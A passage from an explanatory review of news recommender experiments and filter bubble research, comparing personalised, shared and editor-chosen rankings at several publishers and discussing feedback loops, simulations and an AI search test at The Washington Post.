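NRMS kept almost the same mix of categories as the candidates, with a stage ratio of 0.90 for news and 0.93 for sport. ZoRRO doubled the share of news, yet its click-through rate was only 3% lower than that of NRMS. That difference is probably real, since each ranker had about 1.6 million impressions.

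ZoRRO had no target for news, but it showed more of it because it gives recent articles higher scores. Its five articles were published within about 10 hours of one another on average, compared with 21 hours for NRMS. ZoRRO also adds to an article's score for every past click in the same category, which can concentrate a list on a reader's main interest. Its lists were less varied, with an intra-list diversity of 0.54 compared with 0.72 for NRMS, and they included almost no crime articles.

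The popularity list contained as much news as ZoRRO's lists but received far fewer clicks. The number of people who click therefore depends on which news stories each reader gets, not only on the share of news. Kruse and colleagues don't report which categories of articles readers opened, so it is unclear whether ZoRRO's readers opened more news or mainly clicked on the other articles.

### Personalising a shared front page

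In the tests at NU.nl and on POPROX, even the comparison group had personalised lists, but Aftenposten compared personalisation with a ranking that was the same for everyone. Its standard formula gave popularity a weight of 50%, and recency and past performance 25% each. The personalised version based 20% of the score on personal relevance and reduced the other weights in proportion. Holzleitner and colleagues tested it on about 58,000 subscribers using mobile devices, from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024. They counted an article only when the software had placed it and it appeared on the reader's screen.

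| Measure | Shared ranking | Personalised ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Articles opened per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Gini coefficient of sections seen | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini coefficient of sections opened | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Articles shown that got a click, daily average | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Clicks on the most popular fifth of articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

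The click-through rate rose by 14.6%, mostly because the number of articles seen fell by 12%. The number of articles opened per reader rose by only 1.2%. Holzleitner and colleagues plausibly interpret this as readers finding relevant articles with less scrolling. But less scrolling could reduce revenue for a publisher that sells advertising between the articles.

The rates are strangely high. By these figures, the average subscriber saw about 22 articles in a month and opened half of them, although a front page can show that many in a single visit. The log may have recorded only some of the articles that people scrolled past. As at NU.nl, the rate allows a comparison between the groups but not between sites.

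Readers' behaviour after clicking hardly changed. Readers in both groups left 1.5% of the opened articles almost immediately, and the average time spent on an article rose from 103 to 105 seconds. The extra clicks therefore don't seem to have come from misleading headlines.

The mix of sections became slightly more even, and exposure changed more than consumption. World and national news were the two most-shown sections in both groups. Personalisation moved the weekend magazine from fifth to third place and Oslo local news from third to eighth. Politics was the ninth most-shown section under the shared ranking but fell out of the top ten under personalisation, while football entered it. A section that editors care about can therefore lose prominence even when the overall mix becomes more even. This doesn't prove that readers saw less politics, because political articles may also appear under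 national or world news.

Popularity bias also fell, though by less than one of the study's measures suggests. The average article appeared on readers' screens 16% fewer times over the whole test. Holzleitner and colleagues count this as a reduction in popularity bias, but most of the drop would have occurred anyway because readers saw 12% fewer articles. The share of clicks that went to the most popular fifth of articles is a better measure, and it fell by 3.6 percentage points.

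### Comparing algorithms with editors

*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020), an early study at the Dutch financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, compared the five articles that editors highlighted for all readers on the front page with the top five that a recommender chose for each of 115 readers. The personalised lists were more diverse by section, with an intra-list diversity of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the editors' lists.

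Readers also opened a wider range of sections after the recommender's launch. The diversity of their daily clicks, measured by section, rose from 0.48 in July to 0.51 in August. This wasn't a randomised test, so a change in the news could explain the increase. The diversity of clicks fell slightly when measured by the articles' text.

Lu and colleagues found that the recommendations for a single reader covered 12% of the day's articles, compared with 30% for the editors' front page. Across all 115 readers, the recommendations covered 77%. Personalisation gave more articles a chance to reach someone, even though each reader saw only a few of them.

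Lu and colleagues later ran a randomised test with 1,108 readers, from 25 November to 4 December 2019. One group got the existing recommender, and the other got a re-ranked list in which recency made up half of each article's score. The re-ranking raised intra-list diversity from 0.085 to 0.092 and had no statistically significant effect on how high the articles that readers clicked appeared in the lists. These diversity scores are much closer to the paper's earlier scores for text than to those for sections, so they are probably a poor measure of the category mix.

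Editors and an algorithm both choose paywalled articles for the front page of the Norwegian newspaper VG. *Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, compares the editors' choices with the algorithm's over June 2023, using 272 articles and data from more than 50,000 readers.

| Measure | Editors | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy across four categories | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Divergence from readers' category history | 0.29 | 0.28 |
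| Gini coefficient across individual articles | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Click-through rate | 2% | 3% |

The algorithm spread exposure across individual articles much more evenly than the editors did, but its category mix was almost the same as theirs. The entropy of a four-category mix can't exceed 1.39, so a difference of 0.07 is small. A recommender can show readers many neglected articles without changing the balance of topics much.

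The click-through rates are weak evidence that the algorithm chose better articles. Because they are rounded to whole percentages, the true gap could be close to zero or nearly two percentage points. Editors and the algorithm filled different places on the page, and the algorithm couldn't use articles editors had already chosen. The algorithm also stopped showing readers articles they had repeatedly ignored, which would raise its click-through rate even if its first choices were no better. The study covered only paywalled soft news, so it can't show whether the algorithm would have favoured soft news over hard.

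### A test that found narrower reading

An experiment in Germany found that personalisation made readers' clicks less varied. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) worked with a news site that had more than 20 million visitors a month. The test ran for over 20 weeks, from December 2017 to May 2018, and changed only how the fourth article on the homepage was chosen. Editors chose it in the control version. In the other version, an algorithm predicted which category the reader was most likely to click on, then picked an article in that category from the roughly 80 that editors had already put on the page.

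Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's visits with and without the algorithm and found that it raised clicks on the fourth article by about 4%. It needed personal data to achieve this. Editors did better on days with surprising news and for readers with up to three earlier visits, while the algorithm got 18.5% more clicks from readers with 50 earlier visits.

Claussen and colleagues measured variety by squaring each category's share of a reader's clicks and adding up the squares, which gives a higher total when clicks are concentrated in fewer categories. Personalisation increased this concentration, and the effect grew as people visited more often. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to the algorithm's use of readers' own clicks, and much less to the part that follows what is currently popular.

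This is strong evidence that such an algorithm can narrow what people read, because the assignment was random and the test was long. The algorithm was unusually likely to do this, since its purpose was to show people their favourite category. Its effect on all the news a person reads is less clear. The fourth article received only about 3% of the site's clicks, and the researchers assigned visits rather than people to the two versions. Most regular readers therefore saw both, which makes the long-term effects of each version harder to separate. The journal version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* by Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024), includes a theoretical model of when editors or algorithms do better.

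### What each test used as its baseline

These results seem to conflict, but the tests compared different things and measured variety in different ways.

| Site | Baseline | Change tested | Variety measured in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NU.nl | Personalised list | Re-ranking | Each list | More topics |
| POPROX | Personalised newsletter | Location target | Each reader's articles over time | Closer to AP's mix |
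| Aftenposten | One software ranking for all | Personalisation | All readers combined | Slightly more even |
| *Het Financieele Dagblad* | Editors' top five | Personalisation | Each list | More sections |
| VG | Editors' choices on the same page | Personalised choices | The selected articles | Almost no difference |
| German site | Editors' fourth article | Personalisation | Each reader's clicks | Narrower |

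NU.nl's test shows that re-ranking can widen a personalised list, but not whether personalisation had narrowed it, because no group received a shared list. At Aftenposten, the shared ranking depended mainly on popularity, which concentrates everyone's exposure on the same few articles. Basing some of the ranking on personal relevance instead could therefore widen the mix. The same change might narrow it at a newspaper whose editors balance the front page.

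Combined results for all readers can also hide what happens to each of them. Suppose a shared page gives everyone 60% news, 20% sport and 20% culture. After personalisation, a third of readers get 80% news, a third get 80% sport and a third get 80% culture, with the remaining 20% split evenly between the other two categories. The combined mix is now even, so its effective number of categories has risen from 2.3 to 3, but the number for each reader has fallen from 2.3 to 1.5. Aftenposten's Gini coefficients describe combined exposure and clicks, so individual subscribers' lists could have become either wider or narrower.

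That may explain part of the difference between the results from Aftenposten and the German site, but it doesn't explain the increase in sections at *Het Financieele Dagblad*, where Lu and colleagues measured each list separately. The newspaper's recommender used 60 features, including authors, keywords and article length, and didn't aim for one favourite category. The editors' five highlights were also a narrow standard for comparison, because a day's most important stories may come from the same section.

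None of these tests compared a shared page, a personalised list and a re-ranked version of that list on the same site. A publisher could do so by showing each version to a random group of readers and recording the category mix of what each reader sees and opens. Comparing the first two groups would show how personalisation changes variety. Adding the third would show how much of any narrowing the re-ranker reverses and how many clicks it loses.

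## Judging whether readers' news narrows over time

To test the filter bubble claim on categories, researchers have to show that a reader's categories become less varied over time and that the recommender causes the change. Few studies do both. Holzleitner and colleagues' month-long test at Aftenposten can show what personalisation caused, but its results combine all readers and the whole month. A log of one person's clicks over a year can show a fall in variety but not its cause.

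Readers' news can narrow for reasons unrelated to a recommender. During the Olympics, readers see more sport. New subscribers may try many sections before settling on a few. When readers narrow their news by their own choice, researchers call it selective exposure.

The clearest test would randomly give some readers a personalised list and others a shared one, keep them in the same group for months, and compare how much variety changes in each. If $V$ is the average variety per reader, the recommender's effect is

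$$\left(V^{\text{pers}}_{\text{end}} - V^{\text{pers}}_{\text{start}}\right) - \left(V^{\text{shared}}_{\text{end}} - V^{\text{shared}}_{\text{start}}\right)$$

Suppose the effective number of categories falls from 5.0 to 4.0 with personalisation and from 5.0 to 4.4 without it. Personalisation then accounts for 0.4 of the fall, and the other 0.6 would have happened anyway.

### Competing definitions

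The activist Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book, but used it for several worries. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) lists among them fewer chance discoveries, stronger confirmation bias and too much news about sex, power and gossip. Researchers had to choose their own definitions, and *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) attributes the field's contrasting results to this.

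Their review proposes a definition that researchers can test. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* quotes a definition from the same group: "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". The decrease can be in any dimension of diversity and must result from choices by the people who run or influence the recommender. This definition covers both change and cause, but because it allows any dimension, a researcher who tests topic, tone, length, author and political leaning may find a decrease in one of them by chance.

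Albert and colleagues found 116 relevant empirical papers and analysed 40 of them in detail. They describe three common versions of the filter bubble, which differ in what narrows:

| Version | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic exposure | The variety of what the system recommends |
| Narrowing behaviour | The variety of what people open |
| Reinforced preferences | What people want, and whether it becomes more fixed |

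A study can find that a reader's exposure has narrowed but their behaviour hasn't, or the reverse. For example, a site may show someone more and more sport while that person skips most of it and opens the same mix of articles as before.

Definitions also differ in whether they compare readers with one another. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, divide the variety between readers by the variety within each reader's own consumption:

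$$\text{filter bubble effect} = \frac{\text{variance of readers' averages}}{\text{average variance within readers}}$$

Two readers who start with slightly different mixes of sport and politics articles can illustrate how this ratio works, if each sport article counts as 1 and each politics article as 0.

| | Sport, reader A | Sport, reader B | Between readers | Within readers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
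| At the start | 60% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Both turn to sport | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| They move apart | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.8 |

Each reader's news ends up equally narrow in the last two rows, so a researcher who defines the filter bubble as individual narrowing would find one in both cases. Anwar and colleagues call it homogenisation when both readers turn to sport. By their ratio, the filter bubble then disappears, because both readers now read the same things.

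Another approach is to compare people who use a service with people who don't. Bruns (2019), in *Filter Bubble*, argues that there is little evidence for filter bubbles, partly because users of search engines and social media seem to get news at least as varied as non-users do. That is a good reply to the claim that these services isolate people, but it doesn't settle whether a user's news narrows over time, since it could start out much more varied than a non-user's and then become less varied.

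### The feedback loop, week by week

Suppose a site shows one reader 200 articles a week, at first half sport and half politics. The reader clicks on 6% of the sport articles and 4% of the politics articles, and these rates never change. Each weekend, the site retrains its ranker on that week's clicks. The following week, each category's share of the articles shown equals its share of those clicks.

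| Week | Sport shown | Politics shown | Sport clicks | Politics clicks | Sport's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 69% |
| 3 | 138 | 62 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 4 | 154 | 46 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 84% |

In the first week, the clicks reflect the reader's interests fairly well. In the second, sport gets more clicks partly because the site showed more of it, and the ranker treats the increase as a stronger interest in sport. If $x_t$ is sport's share of places in week $t$, then

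$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = \frac{0.06}{0.04} \cdot \frac{x_t}{1-x_t}$$

The ratio of sport to politics therefore grows by half every week, and by week 10 politics has five of the 200 places. The reader now sees and clicks on a much narrower mix of articles, but would still click on 4% of politics articles if the site showed them.

A calibrated re-ranker would do the same thing if its target were last week's clicks, even though it is meant to protect small interests. A longer click history would slow the change. If the target included all clicks since the start, sport would have 70% of places in week 5 instead of 84%.

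Dividing clicks by the number of articles shown removes the problem. The rates are 6% for sport and 4% for politics every week, and a site that allocates places in proportion to them stays at 60% sport. This works only if the site keeps showing enough politics to estimate its click rate. A site that sorts by these rates would fill the list with sport immediately, without any feedback.

Editors can also limit the loop. If they fill half the places and divide them evenly between sport and politics, sport's share of the whole page levels off at 59%. Readers can have a similar effect by finding politics articles through search or a category tab, provided the ranker also learns from those clicks. The European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* describes a project in which the communication scholar Damian Trilling studies both reinforcing and self-correcting feedback loops.

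### What simulations can show

Long experiments on real readers are expensive, so many researchers simulate the feedback loop between readers and the recommender. They can run thousands of rounds and change one factor at a time, but they have to decide in advance how the simulated readers behave.

In Anwar and colleagues' model, every item has a quality and a genre, and every user has a favourite genre. Genres and favourites are points on a line. User $j$ gets the following value from item $i$:

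$$U(j,i) = q_i - |p_j - g_i|$$

Here $q_i$ is the item's quality, $g_i$ its genre and $p_j$ the user's favourite genre. Users can't observe quality or genre exactly, so they combine their own rough estimates with information from the recommender. In each round, they consume the item that seems best and can't choose it again.

Recommendations based on past consumption reduced the filter bubble ratio in this model, but only because everyone moved towards the same popular items. The variety of each user's consumption hardly changed. Recommending the most popular items from every genre worked better, since it made users more alike and widened what each one consumed.

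The model can't show whether recommendations change people's interests, because each user's favourite genre is fixed. It also arranges genres in a line, so a user who likes one genre also likes those next to it. News categories have no such order, so someone who likes sport isn't necessarily more likely to like crime than finance. In the model, items also stay available until a user consumes them, whereas most news articles are out of date within days.

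Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, made the opposite assumption about interests. In their model, reading an article strengthens the reader's interest in its categories, and the increase is larger for categories that already interest the reader more than average. Variety usually fell in the simulation, as expected from an update rule that favours strong interests, but it fell less with collaborative filtering than with no recommender. This may be because recommendations based on other people's reading introduce categories that a reader wouldn't have chosen.

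A third simulation study, *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee, 2023), examined political viewpoint. It used 40,000 articles with political labels and found that the recommender soon exposed simulated users to more extreme content. Like the other two, this study shows what could happen if readers behaved as the model assumes, an assumption that only data from real readers can test.

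### Following real readers over time

The closest match to the review's definition is a study of two western European news sites by Michiels and colleagues (2023), in *How Should We Measure Filter Bubbles?*. Both sites used collaborative filtering. The researchers developed a regression method for separating a change in a reader's recommendations from the other things that affect variety on a given day. A simple model of this type is

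$$V_{u,t} = a_u + b\,t + c\,N_{u,t} + e_{u,t}$$

where $V_{u,t}$ is the variety of reader $u$'s recommendations $t$ weeks after signing up, $a_u$ is the reader's own baseline, $N_{u,t}$ is the variety of the news published that week, and $e_{u,t}$ is the unexplained remainder. If $b$ is negative, recommendations narrow as people use the site for longer. It helps that readers sign up at different times. A week dominated by one story is then the first week for some readers and the twentieth for others, so the model can separate the news from the time since joining.

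Michiels and colleagues found a small decrease in topic variety during the first weeks after sign-up and no evidence of a decrease in political variety. The loop could explain the early decrease, but a simpler explanation is that a recommender has no clicks from a new reader, so it has to start with a general selection and can specialise only later. That adjustment could stop after a few weeks, while the loop in the example would continue. The study also has no randomly chosen group without personalisation, so its evidence on cause is weaker than an experiment's.

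An older study by Sonoda and colleagues measured reading instead of recommendations. It used 2017 data from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei to follow 1,037 people who had joined in May. The researchers clustered articles by how many readers they shared, then calculated the entropy of each person's reading across the clusters. Average entropy fell from 0.718 in the first ten days of June to 0.619 in ten days of July. With natural logarithms, that is like going from 2.05 equally read clusters to 1.86.

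Nikkei hadn't yet introduced the recommender that the researchers were preparing for. The result therefore shows that reading can narrow without one, and that a fall in variety alone doesn't show what caused it. Many of these people may have sampled widely when they first subscribed. Part of the fall may also come from the method, because the clusters contained only about 17,000 of the 70,000 articles studied and covered fewer of the later ones. Someone who read fewer clustered articles in July would tend to have lower entropy for that reason alone.

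The average also combines readers whose variety rose with readers whose variety fell. Variety increased for 355 of the 1,037 readers, and Sonoda and colleagues compared them with the 355 whose variety fell most. Politics articles attracted 39% of the widening group and 27% of the narrowing group, while a cluster of articles about a famous player of shogi, a Japanese board game, attracted 7% and 14% respectively.

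The German homepage experiment by Claussen and colleagues, in which personalisation narrowed readers' clicks, provides better causal evidence because it assigned the two versions at random. The narrowing appeared only after a delay, as expected if the algorithm first had to learn readers' habits. It was greater among people who read narrowly before the experiment, which also fits a feedback loop, although the algorithm controlled only one place on the page.

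Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025), in *More of the Same?*, ran a much shorter experiment to look for changes in what people want. They recruited 200 people online, of whom 166 completed both parts. In the first part, participants rated 12 topics and bookmarked at least five articles. They rated the topics again 48 hours later and received a new feed. For one group, 70% of the feed was similar to their bookmarks and 30% was dissimilar. The other group got the reverse.

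Topic preferences hardly changed, and none of the 12 differences was statistically significant. However, these ratings don't measure the effect of the feeds, because in the procedure that Kasangu and colleagues describe, participants gave their second ratings before seeing the personalised feed. The analysis also pooled both groups, so opposite shifts would have cancelled out.

Average clicks fell from 5.85 to 5.51 with the similar feed and from 5.75 to 4.06 with the dissimilar one. Kasangu and colleagues describe the difference between these changes as not significant, but their p-value of 0.045 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The dissimilar feed may have reduced clicks, although people were no less satisfied with what they chose. The groups also rated the variety of their feeds almost identically (3.80 and 3.82 out of 5), so the similar feed was probably not noticeably narrower.

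### Comparing algorithms' topics with editors' topics

Other researchers compare an algorithm's selection with an editor's. This can show that an algorithm favours certain topics, but a single comparison can't show that a reader's news has narrowed.

Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, studied the recommendation box beside articles on the site of the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. For each of 1,000 articles from one week in September 2016, they simulated which three other articles several algorithms would have recommended. The algorithms chose from a pool of 21,973 articles, and the personalised ones used the histories of 500 readers. The researchers compared the algorithms' choices with the editors' own recommendations and a random selection.

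All the algorithms' recommendations were roughly as varied as the editors'. Collaborative filtering based on readers' full histories gave the most topic variety, while collaborative filtering based only on the current article gave the least. Editors often recommended articles from the same category as the one on the page.

These results are weaker evidence against filter bubbles than they seem, because the main measure was the distance between the recommended article and the one being read. Suppose a sport fan opens a politics article and gets three sport recommendations. These score as diverse because they are far from the current article, even though the reader usually reads sport. Editors may also have intended the box to show related articles, in which case they wanted low variety. Finally, the simulation had no feedback. Möller and colleagues warn that if a recommender keeps under-representing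 rare topics and learns from the resulting clicks, those topics will shrink over time. They recommend testing on a live site for several months.

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, compared the Top Stories section of the Apple News app in the United States, which editors chose, with the Trending Stories section, which an algorithm chose. Over two months, the algorithm's section contained more soft news about celebrities and entertainment, while the editors' section had more about policy and international events. The editors also spread their choices more evenly across publishers.

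But Trending Stories wasn't much of a filter bubble, because the algorithm gave everyone softer news instead of giving each person a different selection. Bandy and Diakopoulos found minimal personalisation in screenshots from different users, and simulated phones in different places received the same stories. They also cite two audits of Google News. One found that personalisation had only minor effects on content diversity. In the other, people with different politics received very similar recommendations, but five outlets supplied 49% of the stories. Both audits suggest that a shared selection can be narrow too.

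The Danish election study is more informative about personalisation because it has a control group. Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg (2024), in *Algorithmic agenda-setting*, ran an experiment on a tabloid's site during the 2022 general election, in which 63,721 readers got personalised recommendations and 16,051 didn't. The personalised group saw softer news and a less varied selection of topics, political actors and issues. The differences were statistically significant but small.

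Einarsson and colleagues also found that re-ranking explained only part of the difference. Personalisation changed what people read, which then changed what they saw. For example, someone who opens a celebrity story may reach a page with links to other celebrity stories. A publisher that measures only the re-ranked list would miss these indirect effects. The study covers a single election, so it can't show whether the gap between the groups would have kept growing.

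### AI search at *The Washington Post*

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that readers' news became more varied but also more like other readers' news. The experiment tested AI search on 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post* from 1 October to 7 November 2024. It randomly assigned readers to one of two groups at their first search. The control group got an ordinary ranked list of articles. The other group saw the same kind of list below an AI-written answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

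The researchers counted an answer as consumed if it appeared on the page, and identified its topics from the articles it cited. The table shows the main results for answers and opened articles together.

| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, all readers combined | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Ten most popular topics, share of all consumption | 41.1% | 36.7% |
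| Readers who got information on widely read topics | 37% | 55% |

The amount of information on widely read topics rose by 69% per reader, even though the ten most popular topics lost share, because total consumption rose by 82%. If the control group consumed 100 units of information, about 41 were on the ten most popular topics. The other group consumed 182 units, of which 36.7%, or about 67, were on those topics. Readers therefore got more information on the popular topics, but the increase was larger for the rest.

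Pairs of readers also became more similar in their mix of topics. Suppose one person reads only about an election and another only about floods, so their topics don't overlap. With AI answers, the first person's mix becomes 60% election, 20% floods and 20% health, and the second's becomes 20% election, 60% floods and 20% health. Both mixes are broader, and they now overlap by 60%.

Most of the effect depends on counting displayed answers as consumption, so that a reader who ignored the answer at the top of the page still counts as having consumed it. When Lee and colleagues counted only opened articles, the concentration of individual reading didn't differ significantly between the groups. With AI answers, 35.1% of readers opened an article on a widely read topic, compared with 36.9% without. Opened articles did shift towards less popular topics, so the answers changed some choices.

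The experiment also provides little evidence about news feeds because, unlike a search, a feed selects articles without a question from the reader. It varied whether readers saw AI answers, not whether a system selected articles based on their past behaviour, so it didn't test the feedback loop. It does show that a change to a news site can increase variety and common ground at the same time, and that a publisher should measure the two separately.

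### Topics, viewpoints and attitudes

Many fears about filter bubbles concern political viewpoints, which categories don't indicate, so a study of categories can't confirm or dismiss those fears. For example, five articles from five parties on one tax proposal have almost no topic variety but a wide range of viewpoints. At the two sites that Michiels and colleagues studied, topic variety fell but political variety apparently didn't.

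Experiments that widened the range of views have found small or mixed effects on attitudes. *It ain’t easy* (2024) describes a test in which 715 people read selections with a low, medium or high level of alternative voices and more or less activating language. A single exposure had at best very small effects on tolerance, political participation and support for policies. Extreme diversification may also have made people less satisfied. Repeated exposure could have larger effects, since one session gives people little time to change their minds.

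In a news app built for the study *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2022), diverse recommendations were about as useful to readers as ones that followed their preferences, and were related to greater tolerance of opposing views.

Narrowing the selection can also affect readers' opinions. In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025), Ludwig, Nikolajevic and colleagues report experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a recommender that favoured readers' own political side made the opinions of moderates more polarised. It did not increase hostility towards the other side (affective polarisation).

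Compared with a random selection of news, a politically balanced recommender reduced affective polarisation among moderate readers in Germany but increased it among those with extreme views.
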